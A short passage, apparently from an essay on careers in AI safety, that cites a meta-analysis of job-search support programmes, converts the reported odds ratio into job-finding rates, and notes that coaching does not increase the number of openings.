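Support during the search can also help. In a meta-analysis of 47 programmes for job seekers in general, Liu, Huang and Wang (2014) found that participants' odds of finding work were 2.67 times those of comparison groups. If 20% of people would find a job without help, that means about 40% would find one with it. The effective programmes both taught search skills and helped people stay motivated. The gain would probably be smaller in AI safety, because coaching can improve applications but doesn't increase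 the number of openings.
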